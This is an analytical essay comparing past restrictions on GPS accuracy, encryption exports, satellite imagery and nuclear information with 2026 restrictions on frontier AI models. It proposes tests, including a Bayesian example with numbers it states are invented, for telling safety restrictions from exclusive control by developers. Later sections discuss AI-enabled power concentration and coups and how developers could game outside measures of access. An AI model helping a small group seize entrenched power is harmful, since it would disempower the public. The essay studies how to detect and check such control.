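A GPS satellite broadcasts its position and the exact time. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and combines the distances to at least four satellites to find its own position. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny error in a satellite's clock causes a large error in the receiver's calculated position.

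The US military designed GPS with a precise signal for itself and a coarser one for civilians. It expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and its own to 10, but early tests showed a much smaller gap. According to *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the US government, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in the late 1970s that civilians get no better than 300 to 500 metres. Officials settled on 100 metres in 1983, and on 25 March 1990 the Pentagon switched on Selective Availability to enforce that limit.

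Selective Availability constantly varied the timing of the satellites' clocks and could also make the satellites broadcast slightly false orbital data. Military receivers held keys that let them remove both errors.

The table gives the distance from the true position within which about 95% of readings fell. The first two rows are official specifications, and the third is the accuracy that the National Research Council expected without Selective Availability. The last two come from the National Geodetic Survey's *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* and were measured at a station in Kentucky just before and after the government ended Selective Availability in May 2000.

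| Signal | 95% of readings within |
|---|---|
| Military | 21 metres |
| Civilian, with Selective Availability | 100 metres |
| Civilian, without it | 30 metres |
| Kentucky station, 1 May 2000, with it | 45.0 metres |
| Kentucky station, 3 May 2000, without it | 6.3 metres |

The Kentucky receiver used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. Cheap receivers couldn't do this, so most people's readings were less accurate.

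### How civilians recovered the accuracy

Civilians found a way round Selective Availability that needed no secret keys. They set up a station with a receiver at a known position and measured the error in each satellite's signal, which they could do without knowing its cause. If the signal made a satellite seem 60 metres farther away than it was, the station broadcast a correction of 60 metres, and other receivers in the area subtracted it. RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* calls these differential corrections.

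A false clock reading affects every receiver equally, so the correction removes it almost completely. Corrections for false orbit data get less accurate farther from the station. Selective Availability mainly made the method more laborious, because the clock errors kept changing and each correction soon went out of date. The National Research Council calculated that with Selective Availability off, a clock correction would stay accurate to 0.2 metres for about 22 minutes.

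By 1995 commercial correction services covered most of the world's populated areas, often with an accuracy of about a metre. Their customers therefore got more accurate positions than the official specification promised American troops. The Pentagon replied that an enemy would probably use the plain civilian signal, which took less skill, and that it could jam or destroy correction stations in a war. The National Research Council answered that an enemy could install a small station in under an hour and make its broadcasts hard to detect. Any country able to build a GPS-guided missile could do this. The council's study called continued reliance on Selective Availability "a strategy that will ultimately fail".

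American civilian agencies were building correction systems too. In 2000 the Transportation Department was spending $100 million to $120 million a year on them. It would have needed some of them anyway, because aircraft need very precise positions, but it was still paying to remove errors that another part of the government had added.

The restriction even hindered the troops it was meant to favour. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US military had too few receivers that could use the precise signal, so it bought more than 10,000 commercial ones. It then set the deliberate error to zero so that its soldiers could navigate, which gave everyone else the better signal too. The Pentagon did the same at the start of its operations in Haiti. The National Research Council's 1995 account contradicts Hein's claim in *Inside Galileo*, a history of Europe's satellite navigation system, that Washington degraded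 the signal during the Gulf War.

### Why Selective Availability ended

Congress barred the Pentagon from using Selective Availability after 1 May 1996 unless it produced a plan for denying GPS to hostile forces by other means, according to the text in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*. In March 1996, President Clinton had set a goal of ending the feature between 2000 and 2006. The Pentagon worked on ways to block the civilian signal in one region, such as a battlefield, without affecting it elsewhere. It finished its last convincing test in early 2000, and Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May that year.

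At the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), a defence official said that this regional ability was the only condition for the decision to end Selective Availability. Another official denied that possible foreign systems had prompted the decision. That may be true of the timing, but American negotiators had already told Europe that they would consider ending Selective Availability if Europe adopted GPS as its standard.

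The government kept its control over GPS after the restriction ended. Officials at the briefing would not explain how regional blocking worked or how large an area it could cover, and said that the decision to use it would go up through the military to the White House. The government took longer to give up the option of degrading the signal worldwide. In 2007 it decided to buy its next generation of satellites without that feature, according to *Selective Availability*, a page on its GPS website.

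### Europe builds its own system

Ending Selective Availability was unlikely to prevent rival systems, though the National Research Council had hoped it might. *Galileo* (1999), the European Commission's proposal for a European system, shows why. The Commission did not want air traffic and other safety services to depend on satellites outside Europe's control. It also feared that a supplier with a near-monopoly might start charging and that Europe could not build an alternative quickly. It asked to share control of GPS, but the United States refused, mainly for military reasons.

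EU transport ministers gave Galileo final approval in March 2002, almost two years after GPS began giving civilians the better signal. American objections to Galileo may have helped its supporters. AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001) reports that in December 2001 the deputy US defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, warned European ministers that it could cause problems for NATO operations. The Independent's *US general fuels rift over Galileo satellite* reports that the French president, Jacques Chirac, said Europeans risked "vassal status" if they abandoned such projects.

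Hein, who represented Germany in Galileo study groups, thinks supporters exaggerated many of the benefits, especially the economic ones. But he considers breaking the GPS monopoly and keeping Europe competitive in an important technology to be sound motives. Galileo began its public service in 2016, 17 years after the Commission's proposal, and has served over five billion smartphone users, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026).

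An American colleague told Hein that Europe's decision to build Galileo, a rival system, was the best investment in GPS because it ended a period of stagnation. But Galileo also restricts some access, with an encrypted service reserved for users that governments authorise.

### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the US government regulated exports of most encryption software as it did weapons exports. A company needed State Department approval to export a product on the US Munitions List. The department had no deadline for deciding, and courts could not review its decisions. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the controls served both to delay the spread of strong encryption, which made foreign messages harder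 to intercept and read, and to give the government a detailed look at new products through licence reviews.

From 1992 companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The limit was 512 bits for a different kind of key, which two computers use to agree on a shared secret. Banks could get encryption of any strength for moving money, because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system. Foreign companies under American control usually got licences for strong products, but this was not a published rule, and a seller often couldn't tell in advance whether a customer qualified.

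The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and suspected a political compromise. The limit was certainly low. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer, which tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take this long:

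| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in about a day, but would need 13 billion billion years to try every 128-bit key. A 40-bit product therefore protected a customer from a nosy colleague, but not from a determined student or an intelligence agency.

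### Whom the encryption controls delayed

The National Research Council concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software. A survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, but many were separate programs that people had to install and learn to use. Some were also badly designed, including a British product that accepted a one-character key.

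The restrictions on encryption mostly delayed the wrong people. Major foreign powers, which American intelligence most wanted to overhear, designed their own encryption, so they hardly needed American software. Ordinary businesses abroad used whatever encryption came with their computers. Commey has a similar worry about AI, that withholding a capability may delay people with few alternatives more than well-funded attackers. It is uncertain how much the restrictions delayed these businesses, because few Americans encrypted their messages either.

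Americans got weaker products too, although no law limited what companies could sell at home. About half of American companies' sales were abroad, and supporting one version cost less than supporting two. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in shops but had to weaken the downloadable version because foreigners could download it too. Most Americans downloaded the weaker version. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption, which users could replace with stronger encryption if they knew how.

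The National Research Council recommended relaxing the export controls but keeping some of them to give intelligence agencies time to adapt. It said that products with 56-bit keys should be easy to export, and that approved companies should get products with stronger encryption if they agreed to provide decrypted information in response to lawful requests. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how quickly such a limit can become outdated by building a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

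The 13 of the study's 16 members who had security clearances also concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified material. By contrast, in 2026 the White House shared its framework for reviewing AI models only with participating companies.

### Bernstein and the end of most controls

As a doctoral student, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the program, his academic paper and his explanation in English. Bernstein sued, and officials later dropped the claim about the paper.

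President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in December 1996, after a trial court had ruled that an encryption program was speech. Oddly, the new rules required a licence to put a program on a floppy disk but not to print the same text in a book. They still treated giving encryption software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, an idea that Commerce applied to the use of AI models in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

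In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel voted two to one to strike down the export rules that applied to Bernstein. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel considered almost no limit on their discretion. An application could also go to the president, who had no deadline, and courts could not review the final decision. The panel held that the government could not make people seek permission to publish under such a system. The panel's reasoning depended on source code, the form of a program that people can read, so the ruling would not automatically protect a company that sells answers from a model it keeps secret.

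The Ninth Circuit's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's decision on 30 September, less than five months after it was issued, so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before they had done so, the government let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a single technical review. It had already loosened the limit on 56-bit products. The lawsuit added to the pressure for change, as did American companies that were losing foreign sales and the spread of free encryption software, which licensing rules could not reverse.

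### The cost of weak versions 15 years later

Some web servers kept accepting the weak export keys long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this, called FREAK and Logjam. A browser and a secure website first agree on how to encrypt their messages. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wi-fi network, could change the browser's request so that the server offered a 512-bit export key, which the browser accepted because of further flaws. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

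Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, explain why the Logjam attack was practical. The key exchange depends on a large prime number, and many servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for a single 512-bit prime, the team could break individual connections that used it very quickly. Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015) traces the weak keys to the American export rules of the 1990s.

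Software makers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove an option that nobody needed any more. Removing it was easy once they tried, and the following year David Adrian told Threatpost that only about 1% of servers still supported the keys behind Logjam. But software makers would never have written that option without the export rules, and the flaws exposed American users as well as foreign ones.

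### Satellite images and shutter control

In the 1990s the US government began licensing companies to sell detailed satellite photographs. Since 1994 the government has been able to order these companies to stop taking or selling pictures of an area when national security or foreign policy requires it, a power known as shutter control.

A stricter rule, the Kyl-Bingaman amendment of 1996, stops American companies from selling images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For many years regulators set the limit at two metres per pixel. By 2012, images from French satellites were on sale at about half a metre per pixel, but American regulators kept the old limit until 2020, when they lowered it to 0.4 metres. Until then, archaeologists and human rights investigators who relied on American images of Israel and the Palestinian territories had to work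 with blurred ones.

In October 2001 the government restricted satellite images by buying the rights to them instead of using shutter control. Ikonos, a satellite owned by Space Imaging, took the sharpest images on the open market. As the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the country for about $1.9 million a month. The military had sharper satellites of its own, although it could use the extra coverage. News organisations and aid groups had no equivalent source, so they couldn't check official accounts of the bombing against satellite images.

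The press would probably have sued on free-speech grounds if the government had ordered an end to sales of the satellite images. Because the government used a contract instead, there was no order to challenge, and the contract lapsed after about two months. A government or a large company could restrict an AI model in the same way by buying all the capacity its developer has to sell, which would look to outsiders like a shortage of computing power.

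The United States used access to satellite images more openly as leverage in March 2025. After a public argument between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine and suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that supplied commercial images from the American company Maxar. Nobody had accused Ukraine of misusing the images. The United States restored access about a week later, once Ukraine had agreed to support an American ceasefire proposal.

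During the suspension, Ukraine could still get images from a satellite owned by ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar works through cloud. A Ukrainian charity had bought the use of the satellite in 2022. The US government couldn't cut off access to it, although one satellite wasn't enough to replace Maxar's service.

### Britain's bomb

The harshest of these restrictions fell on Britain, a close ally of the United States. British scientists had helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the two governments had agreed to continue working together afterwards. But the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 barred the sharing of nuclear weapons information with any other country.

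In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb, which Britain tested off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The Soviet Union had tested its own in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project, so American law had kept the information from an ally without stopping the main rival. The United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb and had less need of the information.

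### When a restriction delays rivals and when it creates them

How long people waited for a substitute depended mainly on how much of the technology they had to rebuild:

| What outsiders lacked | Their substitute | How long they waited |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate GPS readings | Correction stations | Five years or less |
| Navigation outside US control | Galileo | 17 years after the 1999 proposal |
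| Strong encryption in ordinary software | Separate foreign or free products | Little, but the products were inconvenient |
| Sharp images of Israel | French satellites | About 16 years after the 1996 law |
| American nuclear weapons information | A British bomb | 6 years |

Selective Availability failed quickly because users only had to correct a signal they were already receiving. AISLE did something comparable in 2026 when it built its bug finder around small AI models. Galileo took much longer because Europe had to build and launch its own satellites. Training a frontier model from scratch is more like building Galileo, though an AI developer has a shortcut that Europe lacked if it can train on a rival model's answers.

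Governments built substitutes because they wanted control, and better access did not change their minds. Europe went ahead with Galileo after Washington improved the free GPS signal. Britain kept its nuclear weapons after the Americans began sharing again. The return of Fable 5 in July 2026 is therefore unlikely to make European governments abandon their plans for independent AI. Those plans may take many years to carry out, as Galileo did, and in the meantime European governments will still depend on American models.

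Users with privileged access gained less than one would expect from the rules. American troops had too few receivers that could use the restricted GPS signal. Banks did better, since officials allowed them strong encryption that most other foreign customers could not get. Intelligence agencies presumably benefited most from the encryption limits because they could read messages that stronger products would have protected. They would have lost that advantage if everyone had received the stronger encryption.

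Five years before Selective Availability ended, the National Research Council showed that it worked badly. The Pentagon gave it up when it had another way to protect its forces. A critic who wants an AI restriction lifted might therefore achieve more by developing a narrower safeguard than by proving that the restriction works badly.

The Kyl-Bingaman amendment was a better idea than its history suggests. It tied the limit on American satellite imagery to what other suppliers sold, so the limit should have loosened as foreign satellites improved. It failed for years because regulators were slow to update the limit. A similar rule for AI could end a restriction once a comparable model went on general sale elsewhere, if someone were required to check every few months.

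### Where the comparison with AI fails

Selective Availability degraded the signal for hikers and missile builders alike, because a GPS satellite can't identify who receives its signal. An AI developer can see each request and refuse some of them. The public and restricted versions of Anthropic's strongest model differ only in such filters. Restrictions on AI can therefore affect fewer harmless users than the ones on GPS did, but they also make it easier to single out a customer.

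Encryption was hard to control because anyone could copy a program onto a disk or learn the method from a book, and no government could take either back. But a developer that keeps its model on its own servers can end access within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The history of encryption is a better guide to open-weight models, which also spread as files.

Encryption and frontier models also differ in the danger they pose. Strong encryption mainly protects the person who uses it, which is a large part of why weakening it did so much harm. A model that writes working exploits can be used to protect one company's network and to break into another's. The failure of the 40-bit limit is good evidence against selling people weak encryption, but much weaker evidence about whether to sell everyone access to such a model.

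AI also changes faster. The government degraded the GPS signal for ten years, and the most useful thing it withheld stayed roughly the same in that time. By November 2026, a cheaper public model with its safeguards off had overtaken September's restricted version of Mythos. A restriction on one model may end before anyone has built a substitute or won a court case. That makes a single restriction less serious, unless others follow that cover each new model in turn.

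A private lead in AI might also grow in a way that these older advantages did not. Accurate positions don't help an army design better satellites, but a company can use a better model to develop the next one. If that effect becomes strong, a few months of exclusive access could matter more than ten years of Selective Availability did.

These histories are easy to study partly because the restrictions became controversial and most of them ended. Other restrictions have lasted. The US military still has encrypted GPS signals that civilians can't use, and governments still keep the details of hydrogen bombs secret. Few people object to either, since civilians have a good free signal and almost nobody wants hydrogen bombs to spread.

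## How to tell a safety restriction from exclusive control

Civilians could measure for themselves how much Selective Availability degraded GPS, but people judging a restriction on an AI model usually can't use the model or see its developer's records. They also have to decide while the restriction is still in force.

Seven tests can help:

1. Hazard: does the restriction match the danger given as the reason for it?
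2. Insiders: does it also bind the people who impose it?
3. Criteria: can the public read the rules for who gets access?
4. Decision-maker: who decides?
5. Widening: do more people get access as safeguards improve?
6. Substitutes: can people get the same capability from somebody else?
7. Appeal: can those refused access challenge the decision?

The tests on criteria, decision-maker and appeal come from RUSI.

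### The cases compared

The table applies the tests to one restriction from each of the ten cases. The answers are judgements based on public evidence, and several are debatable.

| Restriction | Matches hazard? | Binds insiders? | Public criteria? | Who decides | Widens with safeguards? | Substitutes? | Appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Mostly | No | No | Anthropic | Yes | Partly | None known |
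| Models used only inside companies | Unknown | Rarely | No | The developer | Usually | Unknown | None |
| Cyber verification programmes | Yes | No | Mostly | The developer | Yes | Partly | Can reapply |
| Export order, June 2026 | Poorly | No | No | Commerce Department | Yes | Mostly | Only in court |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Partly | Unknown | No | Government and OpenAI | Yes | Partly | None known |
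| Claude Gov | Unclear | No | Partly | Anthropic and the agencies | No sign | Mostly | None known |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | Partly | No | Yes | Anthropic | No | Mostly | None known |
| Windsurf cut-off, 2025 | No | No | No | Anthropic | No | Yes | None known |
| Account bans | Mostly | Unknown | Partly | The developer | Not applicable | Yes | To the company |
| Degraded GPS signal, 1990–2000 | Poorly | No | Yes | US government | Yes, slowly | Yes | None |

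Adding up the answers to get a score would be a mistake, because the score wouldn't show how much a restriction matters. The Windsurf cut-off does badly on six of the seven tests, but it was a commercial dispute that hardly affected anyone's power over the public. A secret internal model might matter far more even if it did no worse on the tests.

### How well each test works

The hazard test works well for distinguishing safety restrictions from commercial ones. Anthropic had reason to worry about hacking, since Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Fable 5's filters closely match that worry. Anthropic found that they reduced the model's performance on hacking tasks to about the level of the older Opus 4.8 and left most other work unaffected. Cutting off Windsurf, by contrast, did not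 protect anyone from a dangerous use of Claude.

Checking how closely a restriction matches a hazard is a poor way to detect exclusive control. Someone planning to seize power would most want to keep hacking and weapons design capabilities for themselves, and a careful developer would restrict the same capabilities, so a close match fits both explanations.

The insiders test gives "no" for seven of the ten restrictions, so a "no" carries little information. Staff have to use a model to test it. A "yes", such as OpenAI's limit on its own researchers' use of Astra, is more useful because it is rare. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends monitoring how people inside AI companies use their models and limiting access to "helpful-only" versions, which follow any instruction. This suggests a more practical test, in which an outsider could ask whether insiders' use is logged and limited,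 even if the rules differ from the public's.

Publishing the criteria for access lets outsiders check whether a decision-maker treats similar applicants alike. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, whose Articles 91 and 92 set out publicly when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. But public criteria don't reliably show a good motive. Anthropic published its ownership rule, which mainly serves rivalry with China. The GPT-5.6 preview ended in under two weeks, even though nobody published its criteria.

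It is more useful to ask whether one party writes the rule, applies it and gains from the result than to ask who decides, since companies and governments can both abuse the power. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the June order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it, without outside validation. Anthropic has a similar conflict of interest, because it vets security companies that apply for Mythos and also sells Claude Security, which competes with some of them. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), competitive advantage in the security industry used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models.

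Checking whether access widens over time separates the Mythos restriction, which Anthropic loosened within months, from the ownership rule, which has no condition for ending. But this test can mislead when a company releases each model only after building a better one for itself. The public then gets a more capable model every few months but never catches up. A better test is whether the gap between the restricted model and the public one is shrinking.

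Looser filters can also be a misleading sign of wider access. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, a public model, hands cybersecurity requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 did. But Anthropic also deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, so it may hand off fewer requests partly because it is less dangerous.

The substitutes test comes closest to the definition of exclusive control, because nobody has exclusive control of something that others can get elsewhere. Windsurf's case is less worrying than one involving a model with no equal, mainly because Windsurf could offer Google's Gemini. But the substitute has to be available to the people who need it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* contrasts Mythos, then limited to roughly 50 organisations, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber,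 which thousands of vetted defenders could use. OpenAI's model was worse at finding flaws, but a defender who could get it was better off than one waiting for Mythos.

Substitutes also take time to appear. The Stimson Center cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, which would put the arrival of an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. The test does not work at all for secret internal models, because outsiders have nothing to compare.

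The option to appeal shows whether a decision-maker has to answer to anyone, which matters whatever the motive for a restriction. Users can appeal account bans, but Anthropic announced no appeal process for decisions about access to Mythos Preview. This hardly proves that Anthropic handled bans more fairly, since it hears those appeals itself.

### A worked example with probabilities

A sign is evidence of exclusive control only if it is more likely when a developer wants exclusive control than when the developer is following ordinary safety practice. If both kinds of developer would withhold a dangerous model, withholding one is at most weak evidence of exclusive control.

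Bayes' rule makes this exact. The odds after seeing a sign equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the sign's probability under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Suppose a developer has just finished a model with dangerous hacking skills. An observer considers only two explanations for what it does next and starts with a 5% probability that it wants exclusive control, or odds of 1 to 19. All the numbers in this example are invented to show the method:

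| Sign | Probability if the developer wants exclusive control | Probability under safety practice | Likelihood ratio | Probability of exclusive control after this sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the model | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7.3% |
| It keeps its criteria secret | 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 13.6% |
| It offers no appeal | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 19.1% |
| It exempts insiders | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 20.7% |

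Withholding the model raises the probability of exclusive control from 5% to only 7.3%. All four signs together raise it to 20.7%, which justifies asking questions, but safety practice is still much more likely.

Even 20.7% is probably too high, because the calculation treats the signs as independent. A developer that keeps its criteria secret would find it awkward to offer an appeal, since applicants can't argue that they meet a rule they haven't read. If the lack of an appeal adds no evidence once we know the criteria are secret, the figure drops to 14.8%.

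The starting probability matters just as much. Treating the same four signs as independent, an observer who starts at 1% ends at 4.8%, while one who starts at 20% ends at 55.3%. Two people can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a restriction is alarming, even if they agree on all the facts about it.

One strong sign can outweigh all the weak ones. Suppose that a year later the developer is still using the model, nobody else has an equivalent, and the developer has given no new safety reason for the delay. If this outcome has a 70% probability under exclusive control and 5% under safety practice, the likelihood ratio is 14, and the probability of exclusive control rises from 20.7% to 78.5%. Observers would learn more by checking for this outcome than by collecting more examples of secrecy.

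### What could be measured over time

A single restriction can have many innocent explanations, so trends across several models would be better evidence. An outsider could follow five measures, and the 2026 cases already provide some values:

| Measure | Values from 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Access lag | 63 days from Mythos Preview to Fable 5, and 13 days for GPT-5.6 | Depends on the chosen start date |
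| Share of capability blocked | Under 5% of Fable 5 sessions at launch | An average hides the users who lose most |
| Organisations admitted | About 50 for Mythos in April and 200 in early June | Doesn't show how independent they are |
| Countries served | More than 15 for Mythos on 2 June, but only the United States on 26 June | Counts a country with one user like a country with hundreds |
| Price of the top tier, compared with the best public model | Five times as high in April, the same from June | Leaves out everyone refused |

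Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Fable 5 63 days later, on 9 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported the preview on 26 June. The broad release followed 13 days later, on 9 July, and Axios covered it in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The shorter lag doesn't show that the government was more open than Anthropic, since Anthropic still had to build safeguards for the first model of its class.

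The lag for Mythos depends heavily on the dates chosen. It is 105 days counting from Anthropic's first internal use, and 85 days counting from the announcement to 1 July, when Fable 5 returned after the export order. Security teams in general couldn't apply for the hacking skills that Fable's filters block until 6 October, 182 days after the announcement, and most people still can't get them. An index should publish all these figures, with the reason for each date.

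The share of capability blocked is also hard to summarise in one number, because the average in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* doesn't show how much capability biologists lost. A better measure would test the restricted and public versions on the same tasks and report the difference in each field.

A count of the organisations with access needs a fixed date and a clear definition. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) lists about 150 organisations for the Mythos preview, which seems to leave out members who joined before 2 June. The type of organisation matters more than the number. Ten organisations that include a rival, a foreign testing institute and a university critic are a stronger check on a developer than two hundred customers who depend on its goodwill.

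Developers hold most of the data for these measures. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) calls for globally coordinated rules on independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. These rules would not require releasing a dangerous model to everyone, and the funded access would let researchers check the developers' figures.

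### False alarms, missed cases and gaming

In the worked example's invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 developers with a dangerous model want exclusive control and the other 950 are following safety practice. An observer who raised the alarm whenever all four signs appeared would catch 32 of the 50 but wrongly accuse 123 of the 950, almost four false alarms for every correct one.

Waiting a year for the strong sign would cut the false alarms from 123 to about 6. But the observer would miss 28 of the 50, and the warning would come a year late. If exclusive access lets a company extend its lead, that delay could make the problem much harder to fix. Weak signs can justify requests for information and an outside inspection, which do little harm to an innocent company, but forcing a company to share or sell a model should require much stronger evidence.

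Some restrictions would never raise concern because outsiders don't know about them. If only a few executives can use a model, there are no rejected applicants to tell others about the restriction. The Pentagon's purchase of exclusive rights to Ikonos satellite images looked like an ordinary contract. Small restrictions can also be hidden. According to the Stimson Center, Anthropic's limits on suspected distillation were silent when Fable 5 launched, and the company made them visible two days later.

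A developer that knows how outsiders measure access can also make its figures look better:

- It can announce a model late. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview secret until the day it launched Fable 5, the lag from announcement to release would have been zero, although the public would have waited just as long.
- It can publish criteria too vague to limit its choices, such as an applicant's ability to strengthen the security "ecosystem".
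- It can admit many small customers and refuse the few that could compete with it or criticise it.
- It can set up an appeal that almost nobody wins.
- It can release a weaker model under the same name as the restricted one.

Independent checks would make most of these tricks harder. An auditor could verify the date of first internal use from server logs. Qualified and unqualified test applicants could show whether the developer follows its criteria. A regulator could change some of the measures from year to year so developers couldn't prepare for all of them.

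### Other proposals for judging access

Several organisations have proposed ways to judge access or watch for concentrated power, but none uses these seven tests as a set. RUSI comes closest. Besides its questions about tiers, it borrows principles from information security, including giving each user the least access needed for the job and setting a time limit. It applies them to the government's early access to new models, asking whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The seven tests would be better if they also covered whether a privileged user gets more access than the job requires.

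Toh and Jain focus on who should assign tiers. They prefer an independent body to developers or legal thresholds. Developers assign tiers quickly, but their assignments are unverified. Legal thresholds have authority but are slow and crude. Toh and Jain's scheme would show whether a restriction fits the risk, but it would help less with a developer that never submits its best internal model.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* is better suited to finding hidden cases. Longview, which funds work on AI risks, invited projects to monitor changes in the relationship between governments and frontier developers, especially changes made under pressure or in secret; how governments use AI in critical functions; and changes in companies' internal policies and use of AI. An observer can look for these without waiting for anyone to announce a restriction.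 But the information is hard to get, and it covers so much activity that a dangerous change could be lost among ordinary ones.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, gives a definition that can be used to check any indicator. Extreme concentration has three parts: AI lets one actor or a small group acquire power, they use it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Unequal access to models is one way to acquire that power. Unequal access to chips is another, and a developer could also take almost all the economic benefit of AI while selling its models to everyone. The seven tests would miss the last two because they examine only restrictions on models.

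### The objection that motives are mixed and unknowable

Anthropic may have withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, a shortage of chips and the value of an early lead. Even Anthropic's executives might not know how much each reason mattered, so a method that requires outsiders to separate these motives could seem hopeless.

Outsiders can still learn something about a developer's motives when different motives would lead to different actions. A developer worried about misuse would invest in safeguards and then widen access, while one that wanted the model to itself would have little reason to widen access quickly. In the month before it released Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. The added staff and the release are evidence against a wish for exclusive control, but they don't show whether the motive was safety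 or commerce, because a company that wanted more customers would have needed the same safeguards.

Another test is to ask which parts of a restriction would remain if the safety reason disappeared. If someone invented a perfect defence against AI hacking, Anthropic would have no obvious reason to keep Fable's cybersecurity filter, but it would probably keep the filter against distillation, which also protects its business. Such predictions are easy to write down in advance, and a developer could make its own by publishing its conditions for lifting each restriction.

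A company's motive for restricting access will sometimes stay hidden, particularly when the same choices serve both safety and its own interests for years. During that time, the motive has little effect on what happens. It becomes important when safety and the company's interests require different choices, so people outside the company need the power to object before then.

### The objection that sincere safety measures can still create exclusive control

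A company can end up with exclusive control without wanting it. The Stimson Center doesn't accuse Anthropic of malice and allows that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but it worries that less friendly companies could later use the precedent. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* accepts that Anthropic seems to be behaving responsibly, but argues that responsible private behaviour is less secure than decisions made within a legitimate system of rules. A new chief executive, or a government with enough leverage, could take over the company's control of access without sharing its good intentions.

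This objection is correct, and it shows a limit of the worked example, which treats safety and exclusive control as alternatives. The example estimates what a developer wants, but a developer can have exclusive control whatever it wants. The tests on decision-makers, substitutes and appeals are better guides to whether it has that control. The hazard and widening tests can suggest that a restriction is sincere even when the developer imposing it has too much power.

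Anthropic came close to exclusive control with Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave a believable safety reason for restricting the model and later widened access. But it chose the roughly 50 organisations with access by itself and offered no known way to appeal, and its model was some months ahead of anything on sale at writing exploits. Its position later weakened because of a competing model rather than its own good intentions. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 80 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, and the two models were competitive on a test of Chrome exploits.

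*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability, institutional limits and whether people can contest decisions. A restriction could have those protections if it expired after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless an independent body agreed to renew it. A developer with a real safety concern could show the body its test results and keep a dangerous model restricted for as long as necessary. One that wanted to keep the model for itself would have to find a new reason that convinced the body at each renewal. The body would need access to the model to judge those reasons, and it would have to be willing to refuse.
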